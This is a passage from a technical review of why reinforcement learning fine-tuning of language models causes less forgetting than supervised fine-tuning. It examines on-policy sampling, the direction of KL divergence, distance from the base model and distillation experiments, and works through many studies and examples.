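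The SFT arm used correct responses from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. For the two larger models, the table gives the accuracy gain on the target task, then the average drop on the other tests, both in percentage points. A negative drop is an improvement. REINFORCE is the plain policy gradient.

| Model and target task | SFT: gain, drop | REINFORCE: gain, drop | GRPO: gain, drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, IFEval | 25.2, 27.8 | 17.8, 7.7 | 18.4, 3.4 |
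| Llama 8B, MMLU | 11.1, 38.5 | 8.6, −0.1 | 14.6, −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, Countdown | 25.5, 36.4 | 7.5, −0.8 | 60.4, −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, IFEval | 24.2, 5.6 | 5.7, 2.9 | 17.0, 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, MMLU | 9.4, 14.6 | 6.4, −0.6 | 8.4, 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, Countdown | 10.4, 29.2 | 11.9, −0.1 | 29.2, −0.3 |

A third arm, Self-SFT, trained on correct responses from the base model. It caused more forgetting than GRPO, so the fact that a model wrote its own training text cannot alone explain why GRPO causes so little. For the two smaller models, the drop averaged 17 points after Self-SFT, 21 after SFT on the 70-billion-parameter model's text, and less than 1 after GRPO. In three of the six combinations of model and task, Self-SFT caused more forgetting than SFT on the other model's text.

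*On-Policy Distillation*, a 2025 report from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes an even purer case, in which the company fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on unfiltered responses sampled from the same model. The expected gradient is zero at the start because the text comes from the model's own distribution. Yet instruction following got worse at every practical learning rate. The company suggests that any finite batch differs slightly from the full distribution, so the first updates change the model and the remaining samples become off-policy.

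Chen and colleagues also checked whether other parts of GRPO prevent forgetting. Removing the KL penalty made little difference, except for Llama models trained on IFEval. REINFORCE learned less than GRPO in all six cases, which gave it less opportunity to forget. But on Countdown, REINFORCE improved the Qwen model about as much as SFT did and caused no drop from forgetting, while SFT caused a 29.2-point drop. Apart from any KL penalty, REINFORCE with a reward of 1 or 0 amounts to SFT on correct rollouts that the model resamples at every step. Its results are therefore good evidence that neither negative weights nor GRPO's scaling is necessary to avoid forgetting.

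Sampling at every step may not be necessary either. Chen and colleagues' Iterative-SFT arm drew new responses at the start of each epoch and trained until accuracy on the target task matched SFT's. Two Qwen models trained this way on IFEval and MMLU showed little or no forgetting. This result is more convincing because Iterative-SFT ran for more rounds than the two epochs of ordinary SFT, and longer training would normally increase forgetting. However, Chaudhry's repeated RFT arm showed that new rounds don't necessarily recover GRPO's advantage on the target task.

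When Chen and colleagues saved the responses from a GRPO run and used them for SFT, the new model forgot only slightly more than the GRPO model. Those responses came from a different, changing policy, so at the start of training they were less on-policy for the new model than Self-SFT's data. Being on-policy therefore can't alone explain why they caused so little forgetting. The saved responses may have contained something useful that RL had found or reinforced, as in Hou and colleagues' experiments, where text from a GRPO model gave the best SFT results.

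### The mixture-of-Gaussians account

To explain why on-policy training forgets less, Chen and colleagues describe SFT and RL as two ways of approaching an ideal policy π*. SFT on samples from π* minimises the forward KL divergence, KL(π* ‖ π), which heavily penalises the model for giving low probability to anything that π* often produces. RL with a KL penalty corresponds to the reverse direction. If

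π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) × exp( r(x, y)/β )

then the RL objective equals −β × KL(π ‖ π*) plus a constant. Reverse KL penalises the model for producing responses that π* would rarely give, but it allows the model to ignore some of the responses that π* favours. One might therefore expect RL to abandon old abilities more readily than SFT.

Chen and colleagues tested this expectation on one-dimensional bell curves. The target had an old peak at −3, with 75% of the probability, and a new peak at 3.5, with the other 25%. The expectation held when the model was a single bell curve that started near the old peak. By the time the model had gained 0.9 of overlap with the new peak, on a scale from 0 to 1, it had lost 0.64 of its overlap with the old peak under forward KL and 0.70 under reverse KL.

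The order reversed when the model started with two peaks, one near the old target and one at 0.5, part of the way to the new target. Reverse KL moved the second peak to the new target and left the first largely unchanged. Forward KL took probability away from the first peak and lost 0.12 of the overlap. The researchers argue that a real language model resembles the model with two peaks because it can already do many things.

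Part of this contrast may come from the data in the simulation. The forward-KL run was trained only on samples from the new peak, so it could always improve its fit by moving probability away from the old one. The reverse-KL run sampled from the model itself, and at first three quarters of those samples came from the old peak. In SFT, a developer could mix old material into the dataset. When Thinking Machines trained a model on company documents, mixes with at least 30% chat responses preserved most of its instruction following, but no mix preserved all of it.

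The simulation also used only two learning rates for forward KL. The higher one caused forgetting, and the lower one failed to learn the new peak within 1,000 steps, but a rate in between might have done better. Reverse KL also began to cause forgetting when the second peak started farther from its target. The link between RL and reverse KL depends on the KL penalty, which made little difference in most of the language-model experiments. The account helps show how on-policy training could protect old abilities, but it doesn't establish that language models work this way. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld and colleagues propose distance from the base model as the cause of forgetting, and the next section covers their test of four training objectives.

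### Separating the author from the feedback

SFT and RL also differ in how much feedback each response provides. SFT on a written solution provides a target for every token, whereas RL usually gives one score for the whole response. Thinking Machines classifies training methods by both properties and lists three of the combinations below. RFT on saved rollouts is the remaining one. It applies a loss to every token, but the model generated those tokens, so the only new information is the verifier's result for each response.

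| | Dense feedback, on every token | Sparse feedback, one score per response |
|---|---|---|
| On-policy sampling | On-policy distillation | RL |
| Off-policy sampling | SFT on another model's solutions | RFT on saved rollouts |

In on-policy distillation, the model in training (the student) writes the response, and another model (the teacher) grades it token by token. The grade is

log π_teacher(token) − log π_student(token)

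with both probabilities conditional on everything the student has written so far. If the student gave its chosen token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the grade is −2.3. If the teacher gives it 0.6, the grade is +0.18.

Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B-Base with RL and then distilled the result into a fresh copy of the base model. The copy reached its teacher's level in fewer than 10 updates, whereas RL had needed 70. Both methods trained the model on its own responses, so authorship can't explain the difference in speed. Distillation gave denser feedback, but it also started with a teacher that already had the good strategy RL had to discover.

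In *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens*, Nie (2026) ran a small test of on-policy distillation with a deliberately poor teacher. Nie trained the 600-million-parameter model Qwen3-0.6B-Base on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and measured forgetting with TruthfulQA and part of MMLU.

| Model | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 44.8% | 30.0% | 43.6% |
| Mild SFT | 51.2% | 29.5% | 44.4% |
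| Stress SFT | 42.0% | 24.5% | 36.4% |
| Student of the stress-SFT model | 46.6% | 27.5% | 43.0% |
| On-policy RL | 47.2% | 29.0% | 44.2% |

The stress-SFT run deliberately damaged the teacher with a high learning rate and five epochs. The student trained from this teacher nevertheless scored higher than it on all three tests. Nie argues that the teacher still provided useful guidance about what to write next, and that the student could use it without entering the bad lines of reasoning that the teacher would have started on its own. In the version that worked, the student imitated short continuations that the teacher wrote for the student's partial responses, so a single training response can contain text from both models. When the student matched only the teacher's next-token probabilities, its GSM8K score fell to 4.0%.

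No student in the experiment learned from whole responses written by the same damaged teacher, so the experiment can't show that the student's own partial responses caused the difference. Gentler training might have produced the same result. Nie's measure of change in the models' output was nearly identical for the damaged teacher and its student, which counts against this possibility, but the measure is based only on surface features of the text.

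The experiment was also small. Nie used one base model, one training dataset and LoRA, and reports no variation between seeds. The GSM8K scores are all multiples of 0.2%, which would fit a test of 500 questions. Each score would then have a standard error of about 2.2 points, which is larger than the student's 1.8-point lead over the base model. Mild SFT, the most conventional off-policy arm, had the highest GSM8K score among the models in the table and caused almost no forgetting, so off-policy text doesn't always do harm, at least with gentle settings.

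### Changing only the source of the samples

In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) ran the missing control on a larger scale. In their main experiments, they distilled 8-billion-parameter Llama teachers into 1-billion-parameter students on medical, scientific and arithmetic tasks. They separately varied who wrote the responses, the direction of the KL divergence and the learning rate, with three seeds for each combination.

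The best average accuracy was 72% with the students' own responses and 73% with the teachers'. Forgetting depended mostly on the learning rate. With either source of responses, the average score on seven other benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points at the lower rate and fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points at a rate five times as high. With forward KL, the lower rate still gave top accuracy on the target tasks. Students trained on their own responses generalised better to harder versions of Countdown, but this advantage didn't reliably persist after later RL training.

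These results are evidence against the claim that on-policy sampling by itself protects old abilities, although they do not directly contradict Chen and colleagues. Both distillation arms learn to imitate the same teacher, so they may end up with similar policies whichever model writes the responses. In the comparison between SFT and GRPO, the SFT model imitates a much larger model, while GRPO reinforces solutions the model can already find. There, on-policy sampling affects the final policy as well as the training text. If this explains the disagreement, forgetting depends more on the final policy than on which model wrote the training responses.

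Distillation studies often introduce another confound by pairing on-policy samples with reverse KL and off-policy samples with forward KL. In experiments by Piskorz and colleagues, average accuracy stayed between 71% and 73% with forward KL but ranged from 35% to 72% with reverse KL. *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* (2026) reports the opposite for another student model. Forward KL collapsed on the student's own responses, while reverse KL remained stable. The age of the samples can also affect which divergence works better. In *AsyncOPD* (2026), reverse KL was more accurate with fresh samples but deteriorated faster as they became stale.

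Di, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation*, show mathematically that the two directions of KL can also have different targets when a student learns from several teachers. Forward KL leads to the arithmetic average of the teachers' probabilities, and reverse KL to their geometric average, rescaled to sum to 1. If two equally weighted teachers answer a question with two possible answers, and one gives the correct answer a probability of 0.99 while the other gives it 0.5, the arithmetic average is 0.75 and the geometric one is 0.91, so reverse KL keeps more of the better teacher's confidence. If they instead give it 0.9 and 0.001, the averages are 0.45 and 0.09, so the bad teacher lowers the probability of the correct answer much more under reverse KL.

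### Why on-policy samples might help at all

There is a theoretical reason to expect no benefit from on-policy samples in one common form of training, where models learn from pairs of responses in which people prefer one to the other. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of training on these pairs. Offline training fits the policy to them directly. Online training first fits a reward model to them, then uses it to score new responses from the policy. Sampling new responses adds no information about what people prefer, because the reward model's information about those preferences comes only from the original pairs.

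The argument for equivalence begins with a standard model of preferences. The probability that people prefer y₁ to y₂ is

σ( r(y₁) − r(y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The best policy for a reward r, with a bonus for keeping its responses varied, gives each response a probability proportional to exp(r). If the reward for y₁ is 2.2 higher than for y₂, people prefer y₁ about 90% of the time, and the policy produces it about nine times as often as y₂. Every reward function has a matching policy that predicts the same preferences. Suppose the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of functions, and training always finds the exact optimum. Then fitting a policy directly to the preference pairs gives the same policy as fitting a reward model to them and training a policy on that reward, however much data there is. When training also keeps the policy near a reference model, the proof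 also requires the policy class to contain the ideal solutions.

Swamy and colleagues compared offline and online training of summarisation models with DPO, a loss that raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the other one. The offline arm used human preference pairs. In the online arm, the policy generated 25 summaries for each prompt, and the summaries that the reward model scored highest and lowest became a new pair. Both arms used the same hyperparameters, starting model and number of updates. The online arm's win rate, as judged by GPT-4o, was 10 to 12 points higher across different amounts of preference data. The source of the training pairs can therefore produce a performance gap even when the loss stays the same.

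The researchers then tested several explanations for this gap.

| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Online training stays closer to the reference model | Use the same regularisation in both arms | The gap remained |
| More samples make the optimum easier to find | Nearly triple the online training data with new prompts | The win rate barely improved |
| Reward models benefit more from varied data | Take all preference pairs from a single policy | Online training still improved on the offline policy |
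| Reward models generalise better to unfamiliar responses | Compare reward models with policies as judges of familiar and new responses | Reward models did better on both |

The tests weaken the first three explanations without ruling them out. The last does not explain why reward models also do better on familiar responses. Swamy and colleagues suggest that judging a summary is easier than writing one. If so, a reward model can learn a fairly simple rule from limited data, and online training finds a policy that satisfies it. Offline training has to learn the more complicated policy directly, so it searches among many policies that would not score well under any simple rule.

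This explanation predicts that the gap will disappear when judging is no easier than writing. On two-word summaries, online training improved the win rate by only about one point. It gave no improvement when the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a reference summary. Applying that reward requires knowing the reference for each prompt, and anyone who knows the reference can copy it. Another epoch of offline training still raised the ROUGE-L score slightly, so the model had not reached its ceiling. Both results fit the prediction, but shortening the summaries or replacing the reward changes more than the relative difficulty of judging, and all of these experiments concern summarisation.

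In RL with a verifier, each program check of a new answer provides a fact that was not in the original dataset, so the argument that sampling adds no information does not apply. GRPO can learn from this information, which an SFT arm trained on fixed solutions never receives. An SFT arm trained on the model's own verified responses gets some of it, but if those responses come from a single draw from the base model, the arm learns only about solutions that the base model could already produce.

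## Were the two models compared at the same distance from the base model?

The experiments on authorship did not establish why RL usually causes less forgetting than SFT. The RL model may change less during training. A model that stays close to its base is less likely to lose old abilities, and perhaps less likely to gain new ones. Comparing two models at different distances from the base model can therefore confuse the effect of the training method with the effect of the amount of change. Researchers usually measure this distance with KL divergence, and the result depends on how they compute it.

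### Measuring the distance

For one prompt x, the KL divergence of the tuned policy π from the base policy π₀ is

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y | x) × log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

where the sum runs over every possible response y. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. Swapping the policies gives KL(π₀ ‖ π), which averages over the base model's responses instead of the tuned model's and usually has a different value.

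Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses: a wrong answer and two correct ones, with wordings A and B. Two tuned models always answer correctly, but one keeps the base model's relative preference for A over B, and the other always uses B.

| Model | Wrong answer | Correct, wording A | Correct, wording B | KL(π ‖ π₀) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Proportional model | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.69 |
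| B-only model | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2.30 |

The proportional model doubles the probability of both correct responses, so its distance from the base model is ln 2 = 0.69 nats. The B-only model's distance is ln(1/0.1) = 2.30 nats. Both models would get the same score on a test that checks only the answers.

For any model that is always correct, the distance splits into two parts:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = −ln p + KL(π ‖ π₀ restricted to correct responses)

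where p is the base model's success rate. No always-correct model can avoid the −ln p, which is 0.69 here and would be 3.0 if the base model succeeded 5% of the time. The remainder is zero for the proportional model and 1.61 for the B-only model, which moved that much further only to change its wording.

The direction of the KL divergence matters a great deal when a tuned model almost stops producing a response. KL(π₀ ‖ π) is infinite for both tuned models, because they give zero probability to a response that the base model produces half the time. Real models never reach exactly zero, but KL(π₀ ‖ π) depends heavily on how close they come. If the proportional model's rate of wrong answers falls from 1% to 0.1%, KL(π₀ ‖ π) rises from 1.61 to 2.76 nats, while KL(π ‖ π₀) rises only from 0.64 to 0.69.

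A study must also state which prompts it used to measure the distance. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that the distance on an old task's prompts limits how much of that task the model can forget. For a reward of 0 or 1, the reasoning implies that the success rate can fall by at most √(KL/2), which is 10 percentage points at a distance of 0.02 nats per response. A large distance doesn't imply a large loss, since a model may reword its answers and still get them right. The distance on the new task's prompts doesn't provide this limit for old tasks.

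The same paper shows that when all responses have the same length, the KL divergence of a whole response equals that length times the average divergence per token. An average of 0.01 nats per token comes to 1 nat over 100 tokens and 20 nats over 2,000. SFT on long worked solutions changes how much a model writes, so the model that is farther from the base model per token may be closer to it per response.

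A real language model has too many possible responses to sum over, so researchers estimate the divergence from samples. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, compare several estimators. The simplest averages log(π/π₀) over responses sampled from the tuned model. It is correct on average but varies a lot from sample to sample and can even be negative. Schulman's widely used alternative adds π₀/π − 1 to each term, which prevents negative values. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) instead uses half the squared log-ratio. In the three-response example, the averages of these last two estimators are far apart.

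| Quantity averaged over the tuned model's responses | Proportional model | B-only model |
|---|---|---|
| log(π/π₀) | 0.69 | 2.30 |
| log(π/π₀) + π₀/π − 1 | 0.19 | 1.40 |
| ½ × [log(π/π₀)]² | 0.24 | 2.65 |

Half the squared log-ratio approximates the divergence only when the policies are close. Schulman's estimator is right on average if the tuned model can still produce everything the base model can, which is true of real models. But if a model now gives the wrong answer once in a million tries, a sample of a few thousand will usually miss it, and the estimate will be close to the value in the table. Amini and colleagues propose a different correction, which computes the exact divergence between the two models' next-token distributions at each position in a sampled response, instead of using only the sampled token. It is also right on average, and its variance is never higher than the simplest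 estimator's.

### Why the penalty coefficient is not the distance

RL papers often report the penalty coefficient β, but β alone does not determine how far the model moved from the base. In the three-response example, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, the best policy at β = 0.04 is almost exactly the proportional model, 0.69 nats from the base. If the base model had answered correctly only 1% of the time, the best policy at the same β would be 4.6 nats away. The distance also depends on when training stops, since every run starts at the base model, where the distance is zero.

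Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, varied the KL penalty coefficient β while training models with PPO against a learned reward model, and used a larger reward model in place of human judgement. The larger model's score depended on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, whatever the penalty. A stronger penalty worked much like stopping the run earlier, though they warn that this may depend on other settings. Without a penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. According to *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), developers often adjust β during training to keep the divergence near a target. In such runs, the target is a much better guide to how far the model moved than the initial β.

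The ordinary SFT loss has no term that refers to the base model. If every target uses wording B, the loss is lowest for a model that writes only B, however unlikely the base model was to write it. How far SFT moves the model therefore depends heavily on whose text it imitates, though a low learning rate or early stopping can keep it close to the base model in practice. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), SFT on solutions from Qwen3-32B caused forgetting on more tests in a Gemma model than in a smaller Qwen3 model. The paper's explanation is that the smaller Qwen3 model was more compatible with its teacher, although the two base models also differ in other ways.

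Researchers can add a penalty to SFT. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) uses

L = SFT loss + β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

The same β still has a different effect in SFT than in RL. If all the targets use wording B and β = 1, the best policy under the penalised SFT loss is correct 71% of the time and is 0.46 nats from the base model. With the same β, the best RL policy is correct 73% of the time and is 0.11 nats from the base model. The penalised SFT model still moves towards wording B, which adds no accuracy beyond what the model gains from making correct answers more likely.

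### How well distance predicts forgetting

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) tested whether distance from the base model explains why RL causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use in separate experiments. They also trained OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter model that controls a robot, to pick up a can in a simulator.

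Both methods used the same prompts. SFT trained the models to imitate correct solutions from DeepSeek R1 in mathematics and from GPT-4o in chemistry. RL on the language models used GRPO with a reward of 0 or 1 and no KL penalty. To measure forgetting, the researchers tested the language models on six unrelated benchmarks, including tests of general knowledge, instruction following and programming. They tested the robot model on opening and closing drawers.

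They trained dozens of models with different hyperparameters and plotted each model's new-task score against its score on old tasks. For each method, the models with the best trade-offs form a Pareto frontier, meaning that no other model scores higher on one measure without scoring lower on the other. They kept the models within two points of the frontier and fitted a curve to them. As new-task scores rose, old-task scores stayed nearly constant for GRPO but fell for SFT. The fall was steepest in mathematics, where even a small gain on the new task came with a large loss on old ones. In chemistry and tool use, SFT models kept some old abilities at moderate new-task scores but lost them rapidly near the highest scores.

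Comparing frontiers reduces the chance that one badly chosen run decides the result. The listed language-model settings allow 80 combinations for SFT and only 10 for GRPO, so SFT had more chances to find a good trade-off. The learning rates overlapped, ranging from 10⁻⁵ to 9×10⁻⁵ for SFT and from 10⁻⁵ to 5×10⁻⁵ for GRPO. This makes the comparison much stronger than one between two default recipes. But SFT's range included no rates below 10⁻⁵, and the distillation experiments by Piskorz and colleagues showed that a lower rate can remove most forgetting. A wider search might have improved SFT's frontier.

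Shenfeld and colleagues then looked for a quantity that predicts forgetting whichever method produced the model. The best predictor was KL(π₀ ‖ π) on the new task's prompts. Across the language-model runs, a quadratic curve in this quantity accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.71).

This R² does not show that forgetting depends only on distance. If SFT runs cluster at large distances with much forgetting and RL runs cluster at small distances with little, a single curve through both clusters will have a high R² even if distance predicts nothing within either method. The researchers attribute the remaining variation to noise and point out that the errors average zero, but this is true of any least-squares fit with a constant term. Checking whether the errors average zero for each method separately would be more informative.

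### The toy experiment

A small experiment, in which the researchers could train hundreds of models to convergence, provides much stronger evidence. They adapted MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, so that the task was to tell even digits from odd ones. The network still outputs a digit, but any digit of the right parity counts as correct, so 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct answers for a picture of a 4. Many policies are therefore equally accurate, just as a mathematics problem can have many valid solutions.

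The researchers first trained a small three-layer network on this task and on FashionMNIST, a set of clothing pictures, using 500 images of each. They then fine-tuned it on the digits alone and measured what it forgot about the clothing. One version of SFT labelled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1. Another used 0 or 4 for even digits and 1 or 5 for odd ones. RL rewarded any label of the right parity. Each method had about 500 measurements, including those from checkpoints saved during training.

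The two SFT labellings produced different trade-offs between learning and forgetting, but when the researchers plotted forgetting against KL(π₀ ‖ π), the results for both labellings and for RL fell on the same curve, with an R² of 0.96. Using KL(π ‖ π₀) instead gave an R² of 0.93. Measures of change in the network's weights gave at most 0.58, and measures of change in its activations gave at most 0.55.

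The researchers also changed the distance deliberately. For each image, they calculated the distribution over correct labels with the smallest KL divergence from the base model, then ran SFT on labels sampled from it. This distribution keeps the base model's relative preferences among the correct labels, as the proportional model does in the three-response example. SFT on these labels caused less forgetting than RL. In another test, SFT on data generated by an RL-trained network matched that network's scores on both tasks.

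These interventions are good evidence that the SFT loss itself does not cause the extra forgetting, at least in this small network. They fit the language-model results, in which SFT on a GRPO model's responses recovered much of GRPO's advantage. However, the toy network chooses one of only ten labels, so the researchers could calculate the ideal targets exactly, which no one can do for responses of hundreds of tokens.

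### Why RL might stay close

Shenfeld and colleagues next asked which feature of RL keeps the distance small. They compared four objectives on the chemistry questions.

| Source of responses | Correct responses only | Correct and incorrect responses |
|---|---|---|
| The model being trained | 1–0 Reinforce | GRPO |
| Other models | SFT | SimPO |

GRPO and 1–0 Reinforce, which is REINFORCE with a reward of 1 or 0, had similar trade-offs and reached the same accuracy as SFT and SimPO at a much smaller distance from the base model. SimPO raises the probability of a correct response relative to an incorrect one, and here both responses came from outside the model. Its results resembled those of SFT, so negative examples alone did not prevent forgetting.

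The grid covers only one task and one model. It also uses SimPO, whose loss differs from GRPO's, because simply lowering the probability of the incorrect external responses made training unstable. And it has no counterpart to the Self-SFT arm of Chen and colleagues, which trained on the base model's own responses, so it can't separate the effect of which model wrote the responses from the effect of how recently they were generated.

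Shenfeld and colleagues support the finding with a theorem. Keeping only the correct responses from a policy gives the always-correct distribution with the smallest KL(π ‖ π₀). In the three-response example, this is the proportional model. They view a policy-gradient update as a step towards that distribution. Under suitable conditions, repeating these updates leads to the closest always-correct policy that the model can represent. The theorem concerns KL(π ‖ π₀), but their best predictor of forgetting is KL(π₀ ‖ π).

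One of those conditions is that each round of training fits the filtered responses almost exactly, but RL fine-tuning takes small steps instead. In the example, if a model stores one adjustable score per response and follows the exact policy gradient in tiny steps, the probability of wording A grows faster than that of B because A starts more common. By the time the model is correct 99% of the time, it uses A about 30 times as often as B, not four times. Its distance from the base model is 0.76 nats, compared with a minimum of 0.64 at that accuracy and 2.23 for a model whose correct answers all use B. RL doesn't reach the closest policy in this case, but it stays much closer to the base model than SFT on wording B does.

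### Evidence that distance is not enough

Other experiments have found a weaker connection between distance and forgetting. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) measured KL per token on the training data for two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. On one dataset, larger distances correlated with more forgetting of mathematics and instruction following, but on another, BioASQ, the correlation was often negative. Each correlation used only six fine-tuned models, so these results are weak evidence against a general rule, though they show that the rule isn't easy to reproduce in small samples.

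Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, found that an RL model kept more of its old abilities than an SFT model despite its larger KL divergence from the base model. They used the same 3-billion-parameter base model as Shenfeld and colleagues and trained it on science questions. The RL model preserved about 68% of the attention heads they had identified as important in the base model, while the SFT model preserved 52%. They suggest that preserving these heads explains the lack of forgetting better than distance from the base model does.

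This result does not directly contradict *RL's Razor*, because Rojas Nunez and colleagues measured distance on the old tasks' prompts instead of the new task's. They also started the RL run from the SFT model, so the RL model began with the changes SFT had made. Given this setup and a single base model, the result mainly shows that a large change in a model's outputs need not damage its performance.

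### How far the models moved in mathematics training

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, measured distance from the base model on both familiar and unfamiliar prompts. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 47,000 mathematics problems, using GRPO or SFT on correct solutions from Qwen3-32B. One SFT arm used solutions from Qwen3-32B's thinking mode, which produces long reasoning, and another used solutions from its non-thinking mode. The table compares the non-thinking arm with RL.

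| Measure | SFT, non-thinking | RL |
|---|---|---|
| Average mathematics score (base model: 27.7) | 32.3 | 53.8 |
| IFEval score (base model: 69.2) | 41.4 | 70.0 |
| KL on mathematics problems | 0.372 | 0.084 |
| KL on IFEval prompts | 0.283 | 0.019 |
| Average shift in token rank | 10.6 | 0.98 |

Neither model was trained on the instruction following that IFEval tests. The SFT model was 4.4 times as far from the base model as the RL model was on mathematics and 15 times as far on IFEval, so its changes carried over much more to unrelated prompts. For the last row, the researchers measured how much lower the base model ranked the tokens that each tuned model wrote. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) similarly found, in a 32-billion-parameter model, large changes at many more token positions after SFT than after RL. It measured these changes with Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure related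 to KL.

Huan and colleagues did not match the two models on mathematics scores, but the SFT model moved further from the base model despite learning less, which makes the difference in distance more striking. A larger problem is that the learning rate was 5×10⁻⁵ for SFT and 10⁻⁶ for RL. This fifty-fold difference could account for part of the gap in distance, but one run per method isn't enough to tell how much. The RL model stayed closer to the base model without a KL penalty. Their description of the measurement omits the direction of the KL divergence and the estimator, which makes the values hard to compare with those from other studies.

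Some of their examples also show why response length matters. On an algebra puzzle, 390 tokens in an SFT model's response had shifted in rank, compared with 15 in the RL model's. On a request to write a resignation email, the counts were 158 and 14. These totals depend on both how much the model changed at each token and how much it wrote, and the SFT model's responses were far longer. Its email response included more than 3,000 tokens of repetitive text.

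### What to hold equal

Researchers have several ways to deal with unequal distances, and each answers a different question.

| Design | Question it can answer |
|---|---|
| Match the new-task score | Which method forgets less for the same gain? |
| Match the KL divergence | Does the method affect forgetting apart from distance? |
| Compare whole frontiers | Which method offers better trade-offs at each level of gain? |
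| Add a KL penalty to SFT | Can SFT avoid forgetting if it has to stay near the base model? |

In the three-response example, matching the score at 100% leaves one model 0.69 nats from the base and the other 2.30. If the researcher instead stops SFT on wording B at 0.69 nats, and the other two responses keep their relative probabilities, the model will be correct about 77% of the time. The same inefficiency appears as extra distance when scores are matched and as lower accuracy when distances are matched. If forgetting depends only on distance, the distance-matched comparison will show equal forgetting, even though one model learned much less.

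Two models with the same KL divergence from the base can also have changed in different ways. A model that always gives the wrong answer is 0.69 nats from the base, the same distance as the proportional model. Gao and colleagues therefore advise against using KL to compare the amount of optimisation done by different methods. In their experiments, RL moved much further from the base for a given improvement than best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. A comparison at equal distances would have made RL look like the weaker method, even though its best score was higher.

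Matching scores avoids this problem if both methods can reach the same score. Huan and colleagues' RL model averaged 53.8 in mathematics and their non-thinking SFT model averaged 32.3, so a matched comparison would need a much earlier RL checkpoint. That comparison would not measure how much RL forgets at its best. Frontiers show the whole range, but they require many runs and an equally wide search for both methods. A KL penalty on SFT also needs a search over β, because the same β leads to different distances under the two objectives. One penalised run that learns little shows only that the penalty was too strong for that setup.

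The main objection to matching KL is that distance may be a mediator. *RL's Razor* proposes that RL forgets less because it stays closer to the base model. If so, matching KL removes that advantage. Equal forgetting at matched KL would then support this explanation, not refute the claim that RL forgets less in ordinary use.

Whether to match distance therefore depends on why the distances differ. If the SFT model moved further because its learning rate was unsuitable, the difference is a confound, and the best remedy is to tune both arms properly. If it moved further because its targets used unfamiliar wording, while RL reinforced responses the model already tended to give, the difference is part of how the methods work. A developer choosing between the two methods should then let the distances differ and compare forgetting at equal scores or along the frontiers. A researcher who wants to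 know whether distance explains the whole gap should match KL, but this usually means stopping one run early or lowering its learning rate, and either change could affect forgetting in other ways.

The cleanest test of how distance affects forgetting would also hold the new-task score fixed. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) assumes a relationship between KL and forgetting only for policies with equal success on the new task. To test this relationship in language models, a researcher could run SFT on several sets of correct solutions to which the base model assigns different probabilities, then compare forgetting among models with the same score. This would vary the distance without changing the loss function, as the digit experiment did with its label distributions. The sets would need solutions of similar lengths and methods, since differences in either could explain the result instead.

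## Did both methods start from the same model and run as intended?

Most of the experiments described so far started both methods from the same base model. In practice, developers usually run SFT first and RL second, which typically gives the highest reported performance, according to Jiang and colleagues. A model that a paper labels "RL" has therefore often had SFT as well, and the comparison is between SFT alone and SFT followed by RL. Running SFT after RL tends to undo RL's gains. *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners* (2025) attributes this to SFT's larger parameter changes, which may overwrite RL's.

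When RL starts from the SFT checkpoint, the RL arm gets extra training, which could explain a higher score by itself. It also inherits the effects of SFT. If SFT ran too long and damaged an ability, RL can look impressive merely by repairing the damage.

### Gain or recovery?

Jin, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage*, trained two models on a card game. The model must combine the numbers on four cards, using each once, to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all count as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the OOD test, so a model that has learned to write 10 for every face card will fail on many hands even if its arithmetic is sound. The researchers ran SFT, saving checkpoints along the way, then ran PPO from a late one.

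| OOD accuracy | Best SFT checkpoint | End of SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-11B | 17.52% | 8.97% | 15.38% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 19.67% | 17.09% | 19.66% |

Accuracy under the training rule rose throughout SFT, while accuracy under the new rule peaked early and then fell. Comparing only the last two columns shows a 6.4-point gain from RL for Llama, but its score after RL is still 2.1 points below that of the best SFT checkpoint. Jin and colleagues conclude that RL restores OOD ability that SFT damaged and does not create new ability. They report that RL restored 85% of Llama's loss, but their scores imply 75%.

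The test was small, probably 234 hands. A later paper from the same project used that many, and every score in the table corresponds to a whole number of hands out of 234. Qwen went from 46 correct hands to 40 and back to 46. Each score has a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points, so a change of six hands is too small to establish either a loss or a recovery. Llama's changes were larger, from 41 correct hands to 21 and then up to 36, and are better evidence of both.

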